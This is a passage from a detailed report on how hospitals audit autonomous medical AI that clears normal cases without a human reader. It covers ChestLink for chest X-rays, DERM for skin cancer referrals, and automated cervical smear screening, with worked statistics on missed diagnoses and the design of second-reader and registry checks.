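|---|---|---|---|
| Oulu | 1,701 | 156 (9.2%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| Birmingham, interim | About 10,000 | 426 (about 4%) | 15 clinically significant (0.15%) |

If these hospitals had applied Legion Health's threshold of more than 98% agreement to the cleared images, ChestLink would have failed at both when judged against the original reports, but passed easily at both after the expert review. A threshold is therefore of little use until the hospital decides whose judgement to measure agreement against.

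The Oulu readers had good reasons for overruling many of the old reports. They dismissed healed rib fractures and slight thickening of the lung's lining, for instance, because a primary care doctor orders a chest X-ray to look for treatable disease. But they also dismissed findings visible only from the side, including possible signs of a little fluid at the base of the lung, because ChestLink could not yet analyse side views. Such findings could still matter to a patient even though the program could not detect them.

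The team also did not reread the 1,499 images that ChestLink and the radiologist had both called normal. It checked only the wording of the old reports, so any abnormality that both had missed still counted as a correct result. If the original radiologists had overlooked something significant in 2% of those images, the number of errors would rise from nine to about 39, or 2.3% of all cleared images. Doctronic's review had the same bias, because its second physicians rechecked only the renewals that the first physician had questioned.

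One author worked for Oxipit, whose software also sorted the written reports into normal and abnormal. The researchers corrected the sorting errors they found, so the software is a smaller concern than the missing second readings.

The Danish design is better because the panel judged every image. But a panel sees only the X-ray, and some tumours don't show up on one. Later scans and diagnoses would be a stronger test, but the Oulu team had no follow-up data. Kale's team was modelling what would have happened to patients whose diagnoses ChestLink missed, which could show how much harm the errors would cause.

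The Birmingham results also cast doubt on an early claim by Oxipit. Its chief executive at the time, Gediminas Peksys, said that ChestLink had made no clinically relevant errors at its pilot sites, where it had processed more than 500,000 images under supervision. If it had cleared only a tenth of them, it would have made about 70 clinically significant misses at the Birmingham rate. The pilot sites may have had healthier patients or a narrower definition of a relevant error. Staff may also have overlooked some of the misses.

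### Checking after the radiologist has gone

Oxipit promises "periodic audit updates" once ChestLink works unsupervised, and a dashboard through which staff can trace every report. The dashboard shows what the program decided, but someone still has to look at the X-ray to know whether the decision was right. Oxipit doesn't specify what share of the cleared images a radiologist should check.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues, a mostly British group of clinicians that included Kale, examined this problem in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (April 2026). They point out that hospitals usually find mistakes by comparing radiologists' reports, which is impossible when no radiologist has written one. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the images that AI has cleared. They don't think hospitals can rely on reports of harm, because staff rarely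 report problems with medical devices.

Rereading a small random sample would find serious misses slowly, as in Utah's pilots. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, so ChestLink might clear around 4,000 of them a year. At Birmingham's interim rate, about six of those would contain a clinically significant abnormality. If radiologists reread 5% of the cleared images, they would come across one such case about every three years.

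A hospital could also use later events to choose which images to re-read, as Legion could with psychiatric admissions. Radiologists would re-read the image of every cleared patient who has a chest scan or a lung cancer diagnosis within the next year. They would then spend their time on the images most likely to have been misread.

### What worries radiologists

Nash and colleagues support unsupervised reporting in principle but list several obstacles. One is that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Old scarring, for example, may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old with lung disease but worrying in a healthy 25-year-old. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to settle the definition before hospitals use the technology, and they want manufacturers to disclose the definition they used.

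A normal image can also give false reassurance. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend one, but ChestLink analyses only the image. Nash and colleagues propose that the doctor who ordered the X-ray should be able to ask for a radiologist's opinion, which helps if that doctor recognises the risk. A hospital could also send a radiologist every X-ray whose request form lists such symptoms, whatever ChestLink's result.

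Some radiologists fear that they will lose their sense of what normal looks like if AI removes normal images from their work. The published results suggest that this effect would be limited at ChestLink's current cut-off. The share of normal images on the radiologists' list would have fallen from 28% to 22% in the Danish hospitals and from 48% to 37% in Oulu. But the AI would remove the easiest images, which would make the remaining work more tiring and give trainees fewer simple cases to learn from. Nash and colleagues suggest putting some cleared images back on the list. If these images were not marked, they could also serve as a blinded sampling audit.

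Responsibility for mistakes is harder to resolve. Speakers at a European radiology congress in March 2026 said that a human remains ultimately responsible for what AI misses (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026), but with unsupervised reporting, no human has seen the image. Nash and colleagues note that some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital, and that the courts have yet to decide. The question does not currently arise in the United Kingdom, where rules on medical radiation make unsupervised reporting unlawful by requiring a human to sign every report.

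Patients are also cautious. In a survey by Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

The main reply to all these objections is that many patients now wait too long for a radiologist. The United Kingdom has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. ChestLink could give some healthy patients a result within minutes and move sick patients up the queue. Kale pointed out that deploying one program across the NHS would also multiply its errors, and that Birmingham's patients differ from Glasgow's. Each hospital would therefore need its own audit, even after a national decision to allow unsupervised reporting.

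## DERM in the NHS: withdrawing the second reader in skin cancer referrals

Some English hospitals already let an AI system called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, clear patients of suspected skin cancer without a dermatologist looking at the images. The British rules on medical radiation that stop ChestLink from working unsupervised do not apply to DERM because it assesses photographs of skin. According to Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026), 25 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, were using DERM by May 2026, with or without a dermatologist's check.

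The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to adopt. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) puts dermatology referrals in the UK at 1.2 million a year, about 60% of them urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer. Only 6% of the urgent referrals are cancer. DERM is meant to remove some of the other 94% from the queue.

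### From photograph to discharge

Suppose a GP urgently refers Alan, who is 58, because of a dark patch on his back. A photographer or healthcare assistant takes pictures of the patch with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for examining skin, and checks whether DERM is allowed to assess it. Exclusions include patients under 18, lesions wider than 15 mm, open sores, skin hidden by hair or tattoos, and lesions on nails, palms, soles or genitals. These cases go straight to a hospital dermatologist.

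DERM labels each lesion as benign, as an atypical mole, as one of two kinds of pre-cancer, or as one of the three main skin cancers: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma. It chooses the most serious label that is plausible from the image. If Alan's patch is probably a harmless growth but might be a melanoma, DERM labels it melanoma, and a hospital dermatologist reviews the pictures. DERM can propose discharging him only if it labels all his lesions benign.

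At first, a second reader checked each proposed discharge. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes this reader as a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics, who had 48 hours to confirm or overturn the decision. If the reader overturned it, the case went to a hospital dermatologist. This pre-issuance review covered only discharges.

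Without the second reader, Alan's urgent referral ends if DERM labels the patch benign. He receives the result and advice to seek help if the patch changes. If DERM was wrong, probably no one will find the error unless Alan notices a change and returns.

### The first results, with every discharge checked

Thomas and colleagues reported on 14,500 patients referred to University Hospitals Birmingham and West Suffolk hospitals between July 2021 and October 2022. Several of them worked for Skin Analytics, which had set DERM's thresholds to reach a sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and at least 90% for basal cell carcinoma and the two pre-cancers. The company replaced the software halfway through, so two versions can be compared. The table combines the two hospitals' data.

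| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas labelled as melanoma | 165 of 173 (95%) | 76 of 76 (100%) |
| All skin cancers labelled as cancer | 871 of 902 (97%) | 246 of 248 (99%) |
| Cancers, pre-cancers and atypical moles not labelled benign | 1,983 of 2,117 (94%) | 895 of 1,018 (88%) |
| Benign lesions labelled benign | 48% | 73% |
| Discharges proposed by DERM | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges overturned by the second reader | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
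| Skin cancers found among the overturned cases | 12 | 0 |

Version B labelled two cancers as pre-cancers, but both patients still went to a dermatologist. It referred every known cancer and cleared many more harmless lesions than version A. However, it labelled 123 pre-cancers and atypical moles as benign, or 12% of the lesions that needed referral, compared with 6% for version A. Pre-cancers are much less urgent than melanomas, but some become cancerous, and a discharged patient may go untreated.

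Across both versions, the second reader agreed with only 61% of DERM's proposed discharges, whereas Legion Health needs more than 98% agreement at its first gate. Of the cases the second reader overturned, fewer than 1% proved to be cancer, and hospital dermatologists discharged 36%. Most of the disagreements were therefore about something other than a missed cancer, such as a pre-cancer or a doubtful image. This is why Thomas and colleagues based their case for dropping the second reader on confirmed diagnoses rather than agreement.

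The second reader was still useful for version A. At NICE's figure of £17 per second read, checking 1,561 discharges would cost about £26,500, or £2,200 for each of the 12 cancers found. This excludes the cost of the hospital's work on the other 571 overturned cases. For version B, checking would have cost about £30,000 and found no cancers.

### How solid was the zero?

In a commentary on the study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) argued that it could not support using DERM alone. They pointed out that DERM had not assessed a quarter of the patients and that the study did not break down the reasons. They also noted that when version B was introduced, recorded cancers fell from 15.9% to 8.0% of referrals at Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk. A software change should not affect how many referred patients have cancer, and they suspected that many patients in the later period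 were still waiting for a biopsy or its result.

Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, supplied the missing breakdown of reasons for excluding lesions. The most common were large or ulcerated lesions, hair and scars, and technical faults. Excluding these lesions is reasonable because DERM is not meant to assess most of them, but the published sensitivity therefore applies only to the lesions DERM accepts. They also corrected their critics on one point, explaining that the study had counted patients awaiting results as still under hospital care, not as benign. But they accepted that results were missing, particularly in the second period, and that more missed cancers might emerge.

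This weakens the study's most impressive number, the count of zero. Under version B, the second reader overturned the discharge of 734 patients, and the hospital had not discharged 464 of them either. If some of those 464 were still waiting for a biopsy, the count was provisional. The second reader approved the discharge of the other 1,049 patients, most of whom would never have a biopsy.

Dovey's *Evidence-Based Evolution*, an undated set of slides from Skin Analytics, gives later and more extensive data, covering about 31,000 lesions up to the end of 2024. Sensitivity was 97% for melanoma, 98% for squamous cell carcinoma and 98% for basal cell carcinoma, so DERM met all three targets. The additional cases make these figures more precise, but they do not make up for the missing data on patients discharged without a biopsy.

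### What allowed hospitals to drop the second reader

Thomas and colleagues proposed that the second read could end once sensitivity had been at or above target for at least six months at two or more sites. They concluded that DERM's results already justified the change. The law had never required a second reader at these hospitals, because DERM's certification as a medical device allowed it to work without one.

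Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London began using DERM in 2022. During the pilot, a dermatologist from Skin Analytics checked every benign case, and the company wrote that this check would end after the pilot "based on performance". By February 2025 the hospital was discharging patients without the check, and its sister hospital followed in July, according to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* (2025). West Suffolk has also dropped the check, according to Dovey.

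The published reasons for these decisions are mostly general. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with autonomous AI technology* cites 97% effectiveness at detecting skin cancer and 99.96% at ruling out melanoma, but gives no local pass mark. *Deploying AI for skin cancer in NHS* comes closest to giving a local result. It summarises a conference abstract about an unnamed service that moved to autonomous use, and reports 97.3% sensitivity over 10,737 cases. West Suffolk did have its own results in the 2023 study, but they included only 68 confirmed cancers under version B.

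Figures such as 99.96% are negative predictive values, the share of lesions cleared by DERM that are not melanoma. Because melanoma is rare, this share is high even for a system that calls every lesion benign. Skin Analytics' *Over 260,000 patients assessed across the UK* cites an independent analysis of 33,693 lesions, 835 of them melanomas, on which such a system would have scored 97.5%.

Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a report for NHS England, proposed a benchmark of 99%, close to the 98.9% it calculated for dermatologists seeing patients in person. DERM exceeded both at 99.8%, but the benchmark is loose, because it would allow ten missed melanomas in every 1,000 discharges.

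National guidance sets no numerical threshold for withdrawing the second reader. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says the early period helps staff learn to take good photographs and apply the exclusions correctly. Both skills are sensible things to check at a new hospital, but two hospitals could reach "local confidence" on very different evidence. The guidance also moves straight from checking every discharge to checking none, with no stage of retrospective review in between.

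The main argument for withdrawing the second reader is that it would free dermatologists' time. Skin Analytics estimates that, for a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year, the change would free about 900 dermatologist appointments and save roughly £60,000. Dermatologists could also find cancers in those appointments, since about a quarter of melanomas are found in patients in the slower, routine queue or at follow-up visits. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI in action* (2025) gives a discharge rate at Chelsea and Westminster of 54% without the second reader and 49% with one, but the company modelled these figures from the pilot rather than measuring them after the change.

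### NICE's conditional approval

In its 2024 draft guidance, NICE wanted more research before the NHS used DERM. Its final guidance of May 2025 allows the NHS to use it for three years while Skin Analytics gathers evidence. Hospitals must still have a healthcare professional review cases of people with black or brown skin, and must regularly monitor DERM's accuracy. They are to use other safeguards, including review for everyone else, "when necessary". NICE can withdraw the guidance if Skin Analytics does not provide the evidence.

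NICE had two studies that compared DERM directly with dermatologists:

| | Sensitivity for cancer | Benign lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Dermatologists reading images | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| | | |
| DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients | 93.8% | 77.4% |

The differences in sensitivity could have been due to chance, and NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. But neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. Comparing DERM alone with DERM plus a dermatologist is a fairer test of the second reader. NICE's outside assessors estimated that if DERM alone had a sensitivity of 95%, human review could raise it to about 98%. For every 1,000 cancers assessed, that would reduce the number of patients sent home with a missed cancer from 50 to about 20.

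An evaluation summarised by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research partnership, modelled the service with and without the second read. Both versions saved the NHS money compared with seeing every patient in person, but an analysis that also counted patients' health gave mixed results. Two of the four sites, including Chelsea and Westminster, had higher costs and worse health effects.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) originally listed three essential evidence gaps: accuracy compared with dermatologists reading images, accuracy in people with black or brown skin, and the effect on face-to-face appointments. In March 2026, NICE moved the comparison with dermatologists from essential to supporting evidence, and the revised plan describes the existing comparison as "good indirect evidence". NICE now asks instead for separate data on DERM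 used alone and with human review. These data could show what the second reader adds, but only if hospitals can find the cancers among patients DERM discharged.

It is also unclear whether hospitals have to help collect the evidence. Skin Analytics says that the duty falls on the company alone and that hospitals need not take part. NHS England says trusts should collect data together with the company. The most important data are the later diagnoses of discharged patients, which the company cannot collect by itself because they will be in NHS records. Skin Analytics offers hospitals a discount of about £2 per referral for sharing biopsy results from lesions DERM has assessed, but few of those biopsies will come from patients DERM discharged.

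### One thousand discharges and eight missed cancers

Without a second reader, hospitals learn a great deal about the patients DERM refers but very little about those it clears. A referred patient sees a dermatologist and may have a biopsy. If DERM clears a patient who has an early melanoma, nobody records an error at the time. Statisticians call this differential verification, because the tool's result determines how thoroughly anyone checks it.

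In this invented example, DERM assesses about 3,300 patients, of whom 200 have skin cancer. It correctly refers 192 of them and discharges 1,000 patients, including the other eight. One of the eight returns to the same clinic within six months, and two more return within two years. Another three are diagnosed elsewhere within two years, perhaps after moving house or through a routine referral. The last two have slow-growing cancers that are still undiagnosed after two years.

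| How the hospital looks for missed cancers | Found | Measured miss rate per 1,000 discharges | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the same clinic within six months | 1 | 1 | 99.5% |
| Returns to the same clinic within two years | 3 | 3 | 98.5% |
| Diagnoses anywhere in the NHS within two years | 6 | 6 | 97.0% |
| Full examination of everyone at discharge | 8 | 8 | 96.0% |

DERM makes the same eight errors in every row. With six months of follow-up at one clinic, the hospital would find only one of them.

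Thomas and colleagues searched for patients who came back to the same service within six months and whose lesion then proved to be cancer. They found none among the discharges in their study and reported a "service sensitivity" of 100%. Their own paper shows that six months is too short. Before the study, four lesions at Birmingham had turned out to be cancer when the patient came back a second time, and only one of those returns was within six months. DERM had not discharged any of the four lesions, but they show how long patients take to return.

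Longer follow-up creates the opposite problem, because some cancers found after two years will have started after discharge. Skin Analytics has a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert who examine the original pictures and judge whether the cancer was probably already there. This is a form of look-back review, which cervical screening laboratories use more systematically.

### Cancer registries and random second reads

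England's National Cancer Registration and Analysis Service collects cancer diagnoses nationwide. A hospital could send it the identity and discharge date of every patient DERM had cleared, then receive any skin cancer diagnoses made in the following one, two and three years. Reviewers would compare each diagnosis with the original photographs. The registry check would find patients like the three in the example who were diagnosed elsewhere, even if no doctor suspected an AI error.

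NICE names the registry as a possible source of data but does not require hospitals to use it this way. Linkage is slow, so a faulty update could affect patients for a year or more before anyone saw it in the results. It also cannot find cancers that nobody has diagnosed. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in their reply that registries have recorded basal cell carcinoma less thoroughly than other skin cancers. Basal cell carcinoma made up 55% of the cancers in their study. Linkage would therefore be most reliable for melanoma, the cancer where a delay matters most.

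Random second reading is faster. A dermatologist would check, say, one in ten of DERM's proposed discharges before the patient received the result. Like Legion's monthly samples, these checks would often miss rare errors. In the invented example, a sample of 100 discharges would have a 43% chance of containing none of the eight cancers. If the dermatologist behaved like the second readers in Birmingham and West Suffolk, they would still overturn about 40 of the 100, nearly all of them cases without cancer.

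As at Legion, the sample would be more useful for detecting change. If the share of discharges overturned jumped from 40% to 60%, a new photographer might be taking blurred pictures. The second reader was still in place when Skin Analytics introduced version B. A hospital that has dropped the second read would have no reader to compare the next version against unless it temporarily brought one back.

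A dermatologist reading images can also miss a cancer. Examining a random sample of patients in person would be a better test, as with Nolla's acne patients, and would also show how many patients with pre-cancers DERM discharges. These examinations would use some of the appointments DERM is meant to save, but a hospital could do them once before relying on DERM alone and repeat them after major updates.

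### Darker skin

DERM's overall sensitivity of 97% was measured almost entirely in people with white skin. Doctors commonly classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (very pale) to type VI (darkest). Of the 8,571 lesions with a final diagnosis in the study by Thomas and colleagues, only 94 belonged to patients recorded as type V or VI, and only one of those was a skin cancer, which DERM referred. A system that missed half of all cancers in darker skin would have had a 50% chance of referring it too.

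As with Legion's Spanish-language requests, a serious failure in patients with black or brown skin would barely change overall sensitivity. If ten of the study's 1,150 cancers had been in this group and DERM had missed five of them, overall sensitivity would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points.

The study contains better evidence about harmless lesions. DERM cleared 39 of the 88 benign lesions in skin types V and VI, or 44%. About two-thirds of the lesions in this group went through version B, so at the rates for all patients DERM would have cleared roughly 65%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that DERM needlessly escalated lesions more often in people with darker skin, who would then have had to wait for a dermatologist more often than other patients with harmless lesions. Needless escalation is safer than missing a cancer, but a higher rate of it is still a difference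 in care.

Later company data also showed no missed cancers in skin types V and VI, which NICE considered encouraging but too limited to rely on. In the two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists, 0% and 1% of participants had black skin. DERM also cannot assess palms, soles and nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. Dermatologists see those lesions directly, so DERM's results do not cover an important part of this group's risk.

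Keeping the second reader for these patients is therefore a sensible precaution that adds little work. Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically send them to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them, and that this affects about 2–4% of patients. The platform can do this only if somebody has recorded the patient's skin type. Recording was optional in the 2023 study, and skin type was missing for 44% of the lesions, so a hospital that relies on this safeguard has to make recording compulsory. NICE's clinical experts preferred measuring skin colour with an instrument, which is more accurate than the Fitzpatrick scale, but the revised evidence plan accepts the scale.

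No single hospital can settle the question. Showing with 95% confidence that DERM's sensitivity in this group exceeds 95% would require it to catch 59 cancers without missing any. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for fewer than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK, so finding 59 cases would take about 12,000 cancers from the whole population. According to Dovey's slides, DERM has found about 14,000 cancers across the NHS, so combined national records might now be just large enough, provided they include skin type and what happened to the patients DERM would have sent home.

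## Cervical smears: 10% rescreening and look-back review

Skin Analytics voluntarily reviewed the cancers DERM missed. US law requires laboratories that read cervical smears to conduct look-back reviews and to reread at least 10% of the slides they call negative. In 1998, the FDA approved a machine that could clear some slides without a human reader. Cervical screening therefore has a much longer record of audits and unsupervised clearance than the newer AI systems.

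A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the slide under a microscope. A slide can hold tens of thousands of cells, and only a few may be abnormal. Cervical cancer usually develops slowly from earlier changes in the cells, so a patient whose abnormal cells are missed can go untreated for years while those changes are still easy to treat.

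### What laboratories have to check

Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, after press investigations reported that some laboratories paid staff by the slide and let them read far more slides than they could examine carefully. Some women with cancer had received negative results. Such errors are easy to overlook because, after a negative result, the laboratory stores the slide and the patient goes home.

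The federal rules that followed, *Laboratory Requirements*, set a different check for each situation:

| Situation | Required check |
|---|---|
| A cytotechnologist finds an abnormality | A senior supervisor confirms every case |
| A cytotechnologist calls a slide negative | A second qualified person rereads at least 10% of these cases before the results go out |
| A patient has a new finding of high-grade precancer or cancer | The laboratory re-examines all her negative slides from the previous five years that it still has |
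| A cytotechnologist's workload | No more than 100 slides in 24 hours, with a personal limit that the supervisor reassesses at least every six months |

The laboratory does the second reading before it reports the result, so this is pre-issuance review of a sample and can protect the patients whose slides are reread. Up to 90% of negative results are reported after only one person has read the slide. The sample must include both randomly chosen slides and slides from patients at higher risk of cervical cancer. The daily limit addresses the old abuses most directly, and laboratories may not treat it as a target.

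### How many errors the second reading catches

A random 10% sample contains, on average, 10% of the abnormal slides that the first reader missed, and the second reader then has to recognise them. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that second readers recognised only 30% of such slides when any atypical cells counted as abnormal, and none when only more serious changes counted. The zero may come from a small number of slides.

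Rereading also can't find cells that never reached the slide. *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology* (McCrory, Matchar and Bastian, 1999), a report for the American government, attributes about two-thirds of false negatives to sampling, which leaves about one-third that somebody misread. Of every 100 false negatives, about 33 would have visible abnormal cells. A random 10% sample would contain about three of these slides, and a second reader with a 30% success rate would recognise about one. Adding high-risk patients to the sample should improve on this, but probably not by enough to make the second reading a strong safeguard.

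The weak second reading also makes laboratories look better than they are. According to *Surrogate indicators*, most American laboratories report that they detect well over 95% of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. Suppose that a laboratory receives 1,000 abnormal slides and its readers catch 800. The 10% sample contains 20 of the 200 misses, and the second reader recognises six. The laboratory multiplies by ten, estimates that it missed 60, and calculates its sensitivity as:

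800 / (800 + 60) = 93%

The true figure is 80%. The laboratory would get the right answer only if the second reader recognised all 20.

### Why a poor reader is hard to identify

Laboratories must compare each cytotechnologist's results with the laboratory's overall figures. Suppose two cytotechnologists each read 5,000 slides in six months, 250 of them abnormal. The careful reader misses 10% of the abnormal slides and the poor reader misses 30%.

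| | Careful reader | Poor reader |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal slides missed | 25 | 75 |
| Misses in the 10% sample, on average | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Misses the second reader recognises, on average | 0.75 | 2.25 |

With such small numbers, chance can easily hide the difference. The second reader would find no errors by the poor reader in about 11% of six-month periods. In about 29%, the careful reader would have at least as many recorded errors as the poor one. That 29% would fall to about 7% if the second reader recognised every miss, so the quality of the second reading matters a great deal, as does the size of the sample.

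Other measures may not fill the gap. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025) reports a College of American Pathologists survey in which 88.5% of the laboratories that answered the question assessed cytotechnologists by how often a pathologist disagreed with them. Pathologists mainly see the slides that cytotechnologists have flagged, so a cytotechnologist who calls too many difficult slides negative could have a low rate of disagreement.

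McCrory and colleagues mention the criticism that 10% rescreening is expensive and does little to improve sensitivity, but think it may still help laboratories assess and maintain quality. It might do so partly by making readers more careful, since they know a colleague may recheck any of their negative slides.

### A quick look at every slide

Some countries give every negative slide a short second look instead. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, describes a 60-second check of all slides that the first reader had called negative or inadequate. Experts had recommended this over fully rereading 10% of slides because it was as good at preventing false negatives. At least two Welsh laboratories also mixed in slides they knew were abnormal, which tested the second readers in the same way as the planted errors suggested earlier for Doctronic.

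A quick check of every slide can take longer than fully rereading 10% of them, but it gives every patient a second look. A cytotechnologist working at the American maximum rate spends just under five minutes on each slide. At that speed, fully rereading ten slides out of 100 would take about 48 minutes, while a 60-second look at all 100 would take 100 minutes.

Rapid prescreening reverses the order, so that somebody looks quickly at every slide before the full reading. This lets the laboratory measure how good the quick look is. Suppose the full readings find 800 abnormal slides, and the prescreener had flagged 480 of them, or 60%. The prescreener also flagged 120 abnormal slides that the full readings missed. If those 120 are 60% of all the misses, then:

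total misses = 120 / 0.60 = 200

The laboratory can now correctly estimate its sensitivity at 80%. The method assumes that the two readers' misses are independent. In practice, both tend to miss the same difficult slides, so the true number of misses is probably higher. Even so, *Surrogate indicators* reports that prescreening produces estimates much closer to those of blinded studies. Laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom use prescreening, but most American ones do not.

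A Brazilian team compared these methods in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008). In *Improvement in the routine screening of cervical smears* (2011), the team judged the American approach more harshly, calling 10% random review the least effective available method of finding false negatives.

### Choosing slides by risk or by machine

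A laboratory can also improve rescreening by choosing slides that are more likely to contain an error. The federal rules require the sample to include some slides from high-risk patients but let each laboratory decide which patients are high-risk. In Goyal's survey, 78.5% of laboratories included patients with untreated abnormal smears in the previous year, and 67.3% included those with a recent abnormal biopsy. A woman's chance of a second reading can therefore depend on which laboratory reads her slide.

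Testing for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, gives a clearer sign of risk. CAP Today reports that under the College of American Pathologists' laboratory checklist, the 10% sample should now include negative smears taken because the patient had tested positive for HPV.

In September 1995, the FDA approved the AutoPap 300 QC, a machine that could choose which slides to reread (FDA, *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, 1995). Made by the American company NeoPath, it scanned slides and identified those most likely to contain abnormal cells. The laboratory could set it to select 10%, 15% or 20% of slides. According to McCrory and colleagues, the selection should contain 70–80% of the abnormal slides that manual screening had missed.

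If cytotechnologists called 10,000 slides negative and 100 of those were abnormal, a random 10% sample would send about ten of the 100 to a second reader. AutoPap would send 70 to 80 of them by selecting between 1,000 and 2,000 slides for rereading. If the second reader recognised 30% of the abnormal slides they received, random selection would lead to three corrections and AutoPap to 21 to 24.

Targeted selection is much better for correcting errors, but unlike a random sample, it cannot directly show how often readers make mistakes across all slides. It would also rarely include types of abnormality that the machine consistently scores as normal.

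### Permission to skip the human reader

In its first role, AutoPap checked slides that a person had already read. NeoPath then asked the FDA to let the machine read slides first and release some without human review. In September 1996, the FDA's expert panel recommended against this and asked for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary reading on new cases as they arrived (The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*).

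The panel was right to want a separate trial for machines that release slides without a human reading. If such a machine misses an abnormal slide, no person will look at it. When a machine only selects slides for an extra reading, the same mistake leaves the patient no worse off than without the machine, because a person still reads every slide.

NeoPath returned with prospective data on about 31,500 slides and said AutoPap was statistically superior to current practice at identifying a range of abnormal smears, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The panel then voted 8–0 for approval with conditions (The Gray Sheet, *Neopath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*). Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the trial covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories and found fewer false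 negatives and false positives. The smaller number may exclude slides that AutoPap could not process or was not meant to read.

The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. Its approval statement, FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), sets these terms:

- AutoPap may release up to 25% of the slides it successfully processes without further review.
- It must select at least 15% of all processed slides for a second manual reading.
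- Laboratories may use it only on conventional smears, and not on slides they have marked as high risk.
- Trained laboratory staff must operate it under a qualified supervisor or manager.

The insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Mississippi counts patients with symptoms or earlier abnormal smears among those at high risk. A later approval, reproduced by PubAnnotation, extended the same percentages to slides made with a newer method that first suspends the cells in liquid.

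The trial compared two complete systems. In the old one, a person read every slide and a second person reread 10% of the negatives. For 1,000 slides, 50 of them abnormal, that makes about 1,095 readings. In the new one, AutoPap released 250 slides without a human reading. People read the other 750 and gave 150 slides a second reading, for a total of 900 readings. Even if AutoPap released a few abnormal slides, the new system could find more disease overall because AutoPap chose better slides for the second reading. A better overall result therefore does not show that the released slides were safe.

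The approval statement doesn't require anyone to reread a random sample of the released slides. According to the insurer, AutoPap's process replaces the old 10% sample, and it selects slides for a second reading mainly from those most likely to be abnormal, not from those it has released. The federal 10% rule doesn't clearly cover the released slides either, because it applies to cases that a qualified person has interpreted as negative. But if a patient later develops serious disease, the five-year look-back requires the laboratory to re-examine her old negative slides, whether a person or a machine cleared them.

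### The test in Manchester

The best independent evidence on unsupervised release comes from a British trial of AutoPap's successor, the BD FocalPoint. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) included 72,837 smears collected from women in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. The researchers assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading alone and 48,271 to both a manual and a machine-assisted reading. The worse of the two results decided the patient's care.

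The study tested two uses of automation. In the first, automation-assisted reading, a machine marked the parts of the slide most likely to contain abnormal cells and a person examined them. The machine was either FocalPoint or a competing product. In the second, FocalPoint labelled some slides "no further review", which meant that a laboratory could report them as negative without anyone reading them. During the trial, a person still read those slides, much as in shadow running. This let the researchers see what FocalPoint would have missed, without putting patients at risk.

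Automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for precancer that needed treatment. Most cases were missed because the person reading the slide failed to recognise abnormal cells that the machine had shown them. Staff could read 60–80% more slides a day with automation, but generally found the work more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing automation-assisted reading.

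The unsupervised part did better. FocalPoint labelled 22% of slides "no further review", and these included only 3.1% of the detected cases of precancer or worse. A random 22% of slides would have included about 22% of the cases. Of every 10,000 slides it read, FocalPoint would have released about 2,200. Four or five of these would have come from women with detected disease, assuming the trial's overall disease rate applied to the slides FocalPoint read. Among routine screening samples alone, without the extra abnormal ones from hospital clinics, the share of cases missed was below 1%.

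As with DERM's discharges, these figures leave out undetected disease, in this case disease that both the manual reader and FocalPoint missed. In 1999, McCrory and colleagues had called for researchers to address this problem by directly examining a random sample of women with negative results. MAVARIC still provided much stronger evidence than most of what supports newer systems, because it was large, randomised and publicly funded, and it judged results by biopsy instead of by agreement with a reader.

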